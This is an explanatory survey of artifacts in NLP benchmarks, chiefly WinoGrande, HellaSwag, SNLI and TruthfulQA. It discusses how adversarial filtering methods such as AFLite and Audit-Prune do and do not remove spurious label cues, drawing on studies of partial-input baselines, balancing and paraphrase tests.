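In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked directly for artifacts in WinoGrande. They retrained RoBERTa on the full training set and gave it credit only when it answered both twins correctly. Under this scoring, random guessing gets 25% instead of 50%, and a model that ignores the word that differs between the twins gets zero.

They tested the model on complete sentences and on two shortened versions. For the first, they deleted both candidates, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large". The model still had to choose between the trophy and the suitcase, but the sentence no longer showed which was supposed to fit into which. For the second, they kept only the part with the pronoun, "because it is too large".

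| What the model read | Original challenge, pairs | WinoGrande, pairs | WinoGrande, single questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete sentence | 79.41% | 58.45% | 71.49% |
| Sentence without the candidates | 40.35% | 31.05% | 53.07% |
| Part with the pronoun only | 33.88% | 22.34% | 53.11% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Without the candidate answers, the model scored 15 points above chance on the original Winograd Schema Challenge and six points above chance on WinoGrande. Elazar and colleagues conclude that WinoGrande has fewer artifacts, presumably because of AFLite, but still has some.

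The evidence that artifacts remain is fairly weak. WinoGrande's development set has only 284 complete pairs, so the standard error of a pair score near chance is at least 2.6 points, and a six-point excess is a little over two standard errors. The excess also depended on how the team trained RoBERTa. When they reused its original word-prediction layer instead of adding a new classifier, the score without candidates fell to 17.69% for pairs, though it rose slightly to 54.87% for single questions. A pair score below 25% does not prove that cues are absent, because a model that often overlooks the changed word will do worse than guessing.

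The test could also have missed cues because RoBERTa was trained only on complete sentences and then tested on damaged ones. The hypothesis-only models for SNLI, by contrast, were trained on partial inputs, so they could learn whatever cues those inputs contained.

Crediting AFLite with the difference between the two datasets is harder still, because they differ in other ways. The original Winograd sentences are famous, and Elazar and colleagues found websites quoting the trophy sentence in a web crawl that RoBERTa was reportedly trained on, so the model may have memorised it. They also suggest that WinoGrande's less natural sentences may have lowered the scores on the damaged versions. Running the same test on WinoGrande before filtering would isolate AFLite's effect, but they report results only for the filtered development set.

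### Broken twins

AFLite scores each question separately, so it can delete one twin and keep the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues say that about a third of the filtered questions have no twin, but Kocijan and colleagues counted 56%. The higher figure fits the development set, where Elazar and colleagues found that 699 of the 1,267 questions (55%) had no twin.

RoBERTa found the unpaired questions much easier. Elazar and colleagues give its accuracy on the whole development set and on the paired questions, and the rest follows from subtraction:

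- Whole set: 78.3% of 1,267 is about 992 correct answers.
- Paired questions: 71.5% of 568 is about 406.
- Unpaired questions: 992 − 406 = 586 correct answers out of 699, or about 84%.

A 12-point gap on this many questions is far too large to be chance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the unpaired questions may contain artifacts, and filtering could have created them. A rule that ignores the changed word must fail on half of the paired questions, but it can do better on questions whose twin was removed. For example, if the answer to those questions is more often the first-mentioned candidate, a model can beat chance by always picking the first. AFLite's later rounds should catch a pattern this simple if it shows up clearly in the embeddings, but they could miss a subtler one.

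The unpaired questions may also be easier for a legitimate reason. AFLite deletes a twin because its classifiers can predict the answer, and the remaining sentence describes the same situation. AFLite keeps both twins only if both are hard. Pair scoring can't distinguish between these explanations because it leaves out the unpaired questions. A better test would hide the changed word in those 699 questions and check whether a model still beats chance.

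If the missing twins of development and test questions are in the training set, a model could use another shortcut by learning that a nearly identical sentence has the opposite answer. Sakaguchi and colleagues describe the full training set as consisting entirely of twins, and Kocijan and colleagues agree. Taken literally, this means every training question has its partner in the training set, so the missing twins cannot be there.

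The totals are compatible with that. AFLite deleted about 34,700 questions and the team released about 31,700 of them, which leaves roughly 3,000 unaccounted for. The development and test questions are missing fewer twins than that, about 1,700. But these counts are rounded, and none of the three papers reports searching the training set for the missing twins, so the question remains open.

### Evaluation without training

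Elazar and colleagues recommend WinoGrande for evaluation but not for training, because there are too many commonsense facts for any training set to cover. One WinoGrande training question depends on a steel property being harder than a wooden one. This helps with an original Winograd problem about a steel ball crashing through a table, but a model won't learn anything about styrofoam from it. A model trained on 40,000 such questions may score well because it has learned facts that happen to recur.

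To test what models knew before any Winograd training, they hid the changed word and asked six models which of the two words fit. The best model got 20.83% of WinoGrande pairs right, which is below chance. They took this as evidence that the models had learned little common sense from general text. A result from GPT-3, a much larger 2020 model that was not among the six, counts against that conclusion. Kocijan and colleagues list its WinoGrande score as 77.7% without extra training on Winograd problems.

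Their advice still makes sense for another reason. More than three quarters of the full training set consists of questions that AFLite deleted as too predictable. A model trained on them can learn the cues that the filter was meant to remove, and its score then depends on whether the test questions still contain those cues.

### High scores and paraphrased questions

UNICORN, a model trained on several commonsense datasets including WinoGrande, scored 91.2% on it in 2021, close to the human score of 94%. Kocijan and colleagues argue that models reached such scores with little progress in commonsense reasoning, and they point to flawed questions that survived filtering. In one, a doctor diagnoses Justin with bipolar disorder and Robert with anxiety, and the model must decide who had "terrible nerves". It can answer just by associating nerves with anxiety. In another, a waiter cannot cover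 round tables with square tablecloths, and the model must decide which of the two "were square", though the sentence already describes the tablecloths as square.

These examples show that some association cues got past both the human checkers and AFLite. Kocijan and colleagues do not estimate how common they are. Their view of machine common sense is also based on systems from 2022 and earlier, and models have improved greatly since then. But another of their arguments still applies. Kocijan and colleagues, who include several of the challenge's creators, now say the creators were wrong to assume that a machine would need common sense to resolve the pronouns because people use it. If they are right, a model could pass an artifact-free Winograd test without common sense, so a high score on WinoGrande does not by itself show that artifacts remain.

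Rewording the questions is a more direct way to look for cues in the wording. *WinoWhat* (2025) paraphrases every question in the WinoGrande development set and tests generative language models of different sizes on both versions. All the models did worse on the paraphrases. *WinoWhat* also matched the questions against the models' training data to see whether memorising the public questions explained the drop, and found that memorisation had little effect.

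Surviving artifacts are therefore a possible explanation, since a paraphrase can destroy a cue that depends on particular words. However, the researchers also changed how they scored the models' answers, and they acknowledge in an appendix that this may account for the drop. The paraphrases might also be harder to read. The result is a reason to distrust small differences in WinoGrande scores, but it does not identify a cue that AFLite missed.

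Paraphrasing does not always make questions much harder. *HellaSwag-Pro* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) reworked HellaSwag questions in seven ways and tested 41 models. Plain restatement caused little difficulty, but average accuracy fell to 9.01% when the questions were negated, so that the model had to pick what a person would *not* do next. The restatement results are only loosely comparable with those in *WinoWhat*, because Li and colleagues reworded the context and the correct ending but left the wrong endings unchanged, so any cues in those endings were still available to the models.

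### HellaSwag's machine-written endings

The wrong endings are HellaSwag's main weakness. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2026), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to check all 10,042 validation questions for flaws. It flagged 85.1% for having at least one wrong ending that was nonsensical on its own. In one, the recommended car seats are made of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl". Gemini found language errors in the wrong endings of 68.6% of questions, but in the correct ending of only 24.1%. It judged that 8.0% of questions had more than one correct answer.

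Some of these figures are unreliable. Two people checked a sample of 100 questions and agreed on only 40% of them about whether a wrong ending was nonsensical. Gemini agreed with one checker 79% of the time and with the other 47%. There was almost no agreement about which other endings were also correct, so the 8.0% figure deserves little weight.

The tests on models are better evidence. Chizhov and colleagues removed the context from every question and asked ten models to choose among the four endings alone. About 68% of their choices were the same as with the context. This figure includes unchanged wrong answers, so it isn't the models' accuracy without context. But all ten answered the same 18% of questions correctly without it, and two models with 32 billion parameters scored about 62% and 65%, compared with 25% for guessing.

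The researchers then ran a similar check on WinoGrande with Gemma 3 12B, a mid-sized open model from Google:

| | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|
| Complete question | 79.2% | 58.9% |
| Answer options only | 64.6% | 49.8% |
| Guessing | 25% | 50% |

WinoGrande passes this check, but the check is easy to pass because the answer options are usually single words or names, which leave little room for a cue. Gemma also did poorly on the complete questions, so it was not a sensitive detector of cues.

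The nonsense in HellaSwag comes from its machine-written wrong endings. The filter selected endings that fooled BERT, whether or not they made sense. Newer models can recognise many of these endings as implausible without reading the context, so HellaSwag is a clear case of adversarial filtering hiding cues from one model but not from later ones.

AFLite didn't create those cues, because it neither writes text nor replaces answers. Both options in a WinoGrande question come from a sentence that a person wrote, rather than from a machine-written continuation. An automatic check by Chizhov and colleagues still flagged language errors in 39% of WinoGrande's questions, slightly more than in HellaSwag's contexts. Crowd workers wrote those sentences before any filtering, but AFLite could have raised the share of badly written questions by keeping the ones its classifiers got wrong, as it seems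 to have done with doubtful labels in SNLI. People scored 94% on the filtered questions, which suggests that any such damage was smaller than in SNLI, perhaps because three people had checked every question beforehand.

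## Why passing a filter does not prove a dataset free of artifacts

### Cues split between premise and hypothesis

When BERT, RoBERTa and Gemma received only fragments of WinoGrande's questions, they scored close to chance. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a dataset that passes every check of this kind, even though its examples give their labels away. They added a meaningless code word to each SNLI premise (A, C or E) and another to each hypothesis (B, D or F), choosing the combination according to the label:

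| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| Premise has C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| Premise has E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each label appears once in every row and column of the three-by-three table, so one code word alone doesn't help predict the label, but a model that reads both code words can determine it. In the most extreme version, each example contains only one of the nine pairs of code words. A partial-input model then can't do better than chance, while a model with the full input can score 100%.

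This example proves that a dataset can contain artifacts even when a partial-input model scores at chance. It doesn't show that real datasets contain cues split across parts of the input, since crowd workers don't deliberately encode labels in what they write.

Feng and colleagues therefore looked for a split cue in ordinary SNLI. A BERT model that received only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. When it also received the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6%, which is 15% fewer errors. In one example that the hypothesis-only model got wrong, the noun was "camera" and the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying". The training data contains children who smile at cameras, and the model with the noun correctly chose "contradiction". Some of the gain may be legitimate, though. In another example, the noun was "train" and the hypothesis was that a boy is playing with toys, and a train is often a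 toy.

AFLite has an advantage over partial-input baselines because its embeddings represent the whole input. But if the embeddings encoded only which code words were present, its logistic regressions could not use them to predict the label, because each word occurs equally often with every label. The embeddings would have to encode the combination itself, and here they probably would. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 10% of SNLI, about 55,000 pairs, and took the embeddings from the layer just before the output. A network that has learned to use a pattern must encode it there in a form its simple output layer can use, so AFLite's linear classifiers can usually use it too.

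Cues that the adversary did not learn from its training sample are more likely to survive filtering. A cue that occurs in one pair in 10,000 would appear only five or six times in the sample's 55,000 pairs, but about 50 times in the rest of the dataset. A later model with better pretraining might learn the cue from those 50 or so pairs.

### Competency problems

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) look for artifacts with a statistical test instead of a trained model. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature, such as one word, gives any information about the label. With two labels, this means p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature xᵢ. "Amazing" is more common in positive film reviews than in negative ones, but a competent reader knows that it can follow "not" or be sarcastic. By this definition, every correlation between a single word and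 a label is an artifact, even one that reflects how people write.

They then model how biased writers produce such correlations. A writer draws examples from an unbiased source. Whenever an example contains "amazing" but is negative, the writer rejects it with probability r and draws again. The unbiased source has as many positive as negative examples with the word. For every positive example that gets through, only 1 − r negative ones do, so the share of positive examples among those with the word is

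1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

With r = 0 the share is 0.5, and with r = 1 the word always signals a positive label. With r = 0.5 it is 1/1.5, or 0.667. Collecting more data from the same writers doesn't change this share, but it makes the bias easier to detect. For a word that occurs n times, the test statistic is

z = (observed share − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n)

If the observed share is 0.667, z is 1 for a word that occurs 9 times and 10 for a word that occurs 900 times. Because Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words in SNLI, they set a very cautious threshold of roughly z = 5. In the two-label example, a word with r = 0.5 crosses that threshold at about 225 occurrences.

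A very large number of SNLI words crossed the threshold, including "for" and "to", which are weakly associated with the neutral label. To test whether models use such weak cues, the team gave single words to an SNLI-trained ALBERT model, a compact relative of BERT. The model gave each label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability for the 50 words most strongly associated with it than for the 50 least associated. One-word inputs are unnatural, so the effect in full sentences may differ.

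The dependence on n makes small datasets look cleaner than they are. A word with r = 0.5 and 300 occurrences has a z-score of 5.8, high enough to count as an artifact. Deleting two thirds of the dataset at random leaves about 100 occurrences and lowers the z-score to 3.3. The word now passes the test, although it predicts the label as well as before. Researchers must therefore compare the filtered set with a random subset of the same size to show by this measure that filtering has reduced artifacts.

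Gardner and colleagues have mixed views on filtering. They call it "somewhat unsatisfying" to delete whole examples because of a single feature. They also warn that filtering could remove nearly every example containing a strongly biased word, such as "nobody" in SNLI. A model trained on the remaining examples would have little chance to learn how the word works.

Their own experiment, however, supports filtering. They took the SNLI examples that Dataset Cartography classes as ambiguous, balanced the labels, and compared them with a random SNLI sample of the same size. Ambiguous examples are those on which a model's confidence varied most during training. They contained far fewer words with a detectable bias, and both mild and extreme correlations had shrunk. Dataset Cartography doesn't select examples by their words, so this is good evidence that a model-based filter can reduce artifacts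 that nobody has listed. AFLite selects examples by a different rule, so the result supports it only by analogy.

### Balancing words, then pairs of words

A dataset can pass the single-word test and still contain cues in combinations of words. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives four training examples in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so the data meets Gardner and colleagues' definition. But a model can get every training example right by memorising the pairs. It will then misclassify "not very good", which contains "very good", and have no basis for classifying "good" on its own.

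Balancing the pairs as well would remove that shortcut, but it can also remove the task. Schwartz and Stanovsky use the XOR function, whose output is 1 when exactly one of two binary digits is 1:

| Input | Correct label | Label to add to balance the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 1 | 0 | 1 |

The correct examples are already balanced for single digits, and a model can learn the function from them. Balancing pairs of digits requires every input to also appear with the wrong label, which leaves nothing to learn. Similarly, if the longest text in a dataset has n words, balancing every combination of up to n words removes all the information about the labels.

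Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that adversarial filtering approaches this extreme as adversaries improve. An adversary that had fully learned a task would correctly predict every clear, correctly labelled example, so the filter would tend to keep ambiguous and mislabelled ones. Human agreement is lower on filtered SNLI, which suggests that this has already begun.

Another objection is that some of the correlations should not be removed at all. People rely on default assumptions when a text leaves things out, such as that an elephant is taller than a zebra or that someone who receives a gift is happy. These assumptions sometimes fail, but a model without them would understand less. The objection matters particularly for WinoGrande because filtering out predictable commonsense questions may remove ordinary common sense from the dataset.

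The argument is weaker against moderate filtering. The XOR example shows that balancing everything is self-defeating, but AFLite does not try to do that. Schwartz and Stanovsky concede that such filtering removes some spurious correlations and can improve generalisation. They leave open whether a dataset can be free of spurious correlations and still teach the task.

Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, argue that subtle biases remain in filtered training sets, where researchers can't easily track them or tell whether a model has learned to ignore them. For research on robust models, they propose the reverse of filtering: train models on the biased examples, about 80% of a typical dataset, and test them on the examples where the biases fail. Accuracy fell by 10 to 32 points on average, depending on how they identified the biased examples.

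This is a demanding test of a model, but it doesn't measure which artifacts remain after AFLite, because none of the four datasets in the experiment came from AFLite. One of the experiment's methods also selects test examples that are hard for a model to learn, and Swayamdipta and colleagues found that many such examples in SNLI have doubtful labels.

### Correlations that belong to the task

A correlation that survives filtering is a problem only if it will mislead a model. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, separates whether a correlation exists from whether it will mislead, using simple restaurant reviews such as "the pizza was delicious". If the reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "delicious" predict a positive label. But changing "pizza" to "sushi" never changes a sentence's sentiment, while changing "delicious" to "disappointing" does. The correlation with "pizza"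 will fail as soon as the reviewers have different tastes, whereas the correlation with "delicious" will fail only if the word changes its meaning or negation becomes much more common.

Gardner and colleagues' definition treats both harmful and harmless correlations with the label as artifacts. In Eisenstein's example, a dataset is free of artifacts under this definition only if liking pizza is unrelated to the sentiment and exactly half of both the positive and the negative reviews contain a negation such as "isn't". Real text almost never satisfies these conditions. Eisenstein concludes that a word must correlate with the label to be a spurious cue in the causal sense, but that correlation alone does not make it one. Identifying the harmful correlations requires some knowledge of the task, which AFLite's predictability score does not include.

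Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, make a similar distinction and test its consequences. Some features are irrelevant to the label, like a director's name in a film review, while others are necessary for determining the label but not sufficient. For example, a reader needs the word "not" to tell whether "The differential will not grow" contradicts a premise, but "not" alone doesn't determine the label.

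The team formalised this with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature with something else that fits changes the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label produces the label in question. A director's name scores low on both, whereas negation scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency.

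Joshi and colleagues then balanced the labels in MultiNLI for one irrelevant feature and one necessary feature. The irrelevant feature was a pair of exclamation marks that they had added to the end of some hypotheses. A RoBERTa model trained only on examples with the marks did about as well on examples without them. The necessary feature was word overlap between premise and hypothesis. Although overlap did not predict the label in the balanced data, a model trained on high-overlap examples did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially entailed pairs. Low-overlap pairs often require different knowledge, for example that someone who lives in northern Canada lives in a cold place.

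Another experiment removed the information about each feature from RoBERTa's internal representations. Removing information about overlap sharply lowered accuracy on the tested examples, while removing information about the exclamation marks had little effect.

These experiments did not use AFLite, but they affect how to judge it. If a director's name still predicts the label after filtering, the filter has missed an artifact, but if the word "not" still predicts it, the filter may have kept a legitimate part of the task.

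AFLite's transfer gains on HANS are also hard to interpret. After training on MultiNLI, RoBERTa correctly classified only 56.2% of the non-entailed HANS examples, compared with 93.6% of the non-entailed, high-overlap examples in MultiNLI. HANS contains grammatical constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as passives, so a low score can reflect unfamiliar grammar as well as reliance on overlap. Some of the gain from filtering could therefore have come from better handling of grammar.

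### How deletion can create a cue

Deleting examples can make a cue predict the opposite label. Suppose that 1,000 examples in a hypothetical dataset contain a certain word, and 900 of them share a label. If a filter deletes 800 of the 900, then 100 examples remain with each label, and the word carries no information about the label. If it deletes 870, only 30 remain, against 100 with the other label. The word now predicts the other label 77% of the time (100/130), with a z-score of about 6.

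AFLite retrains its classifiers between rounds, which limits how far it can overcorrect a word's association with a label. Suppose a word appears in 900 examples with one label and 100 with the other, and the classifiers have only this word to go by. Nearly every classifier predicts the majority label, so the majority examples get high predictability scores and AFLite deletes some of them. Near balance, the random draws of training examples determine which label a classifier prefers, and the scores fall towards 0.5. If a round overshoots and leaves 30 examples with the first label against 100 with the second, the next classifiers prefer the second label, and AFLite starts deleting examples that have it.

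This correction can fail even if the embeddings encode the reversed cue in a form that linear classifiers can use. A word that occurs in only 130 of 12,000 examples may have too little influence on the classifiers for them to learn it. AFLite also trains no new classifiers after its last deletions, so it cannot correct an overshoot in the final round. The WinoGrande questions that lost their twins may contain a real cue of this kind, though the evidence is indirect.

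### Pruning by named features

The filter that Namjoo and colleagues applied to TruthfulQA targets six named features of an answer: its number of negation words, whether it opens with a negation, how often it hedges, its word count, its average word length and how varied its vocabulary is.

Their method, Audit-Prune, trains a logistic regression on these features to separate true answers from false ones. It then scores each question by how much its two answers differ in the direction that helps the classifier, giving more weight to the features the classifier relies on most. It deletes the question with the highest score, refits the classifier and repeats. Once the classifier has almost no signal left, Audit-Prune rechecks the deleted questions and restores those that don't bring the signal back.

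This lowered the classifier's accuracy from 68.9% to 52.2%, close to chance. It also removed 314 of the 790 questions, not counting the 89 that the last step restored.

The team also tried scoring every question once and deleting in that fixed order. The probability that the classifier ranked a true answer above a false one then never fell below 0.583. When they refitted the classifier as they deleted, it fell to 0.509 with 401 questions left. This is evidence from real data that a filter needs to update its scores as it deletes.

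The losses varied by category. Only 1 of 10 questions on politics and 6 of 22 on superstitions survived, compared with 78 of 100 in the general misconceptions category. Negation is probably part of the reason. The word "nothing" occurs in 61 true answers and no false ones, and for many superstitions the correct answer is that nothing happens. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that negation may be appropriate in such answers. For these questions, negation is close to what Joshi and colleagues call a necessary feature, so a filter that treats it only as a cue also removes part of the subject matter.

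To test whether the pruning helps, they wrote new questions whose false answers contained the negations and hedges typical of true answers in TruthfulQA. They trained simple classifiers on embeddings from nine language models, using either the full or the pruned dataset. Eight of the nine classifiers did better on these questions after training on the pruned data, five of them by a statistically significant margin. With embeddings from Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy rose from 26.7% to 45.0%, which is still below chance, so the pruning had reduced that classifier's reliance on negations and hedges but not eliminated it. Accuracy on naturally written questions did not change significantly for any of the nine.

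All of this evidence concerns the six features the filter targets. Audit-Prune can't detect a cue in the choice of content words or in sentence structure unless the cue also affects one of those features. It also doesn't use the question, so it would miss a cue that appears only in the combination of question and answer, as with Feng and colleagues' code words.

Richer models extract more information from the answers. Namjoo and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Chandak and colleagues in which a small language model, trained to choose between TruthfulQA's answers without seeing the questions, reached 83% accuracy on the full dataset. Some of that accuracy must come from knowledge, because a model can often recognise a popular myth without the question. Neither the six features nor AFLite's embeddings can separate that knowledge from the remaining cues.
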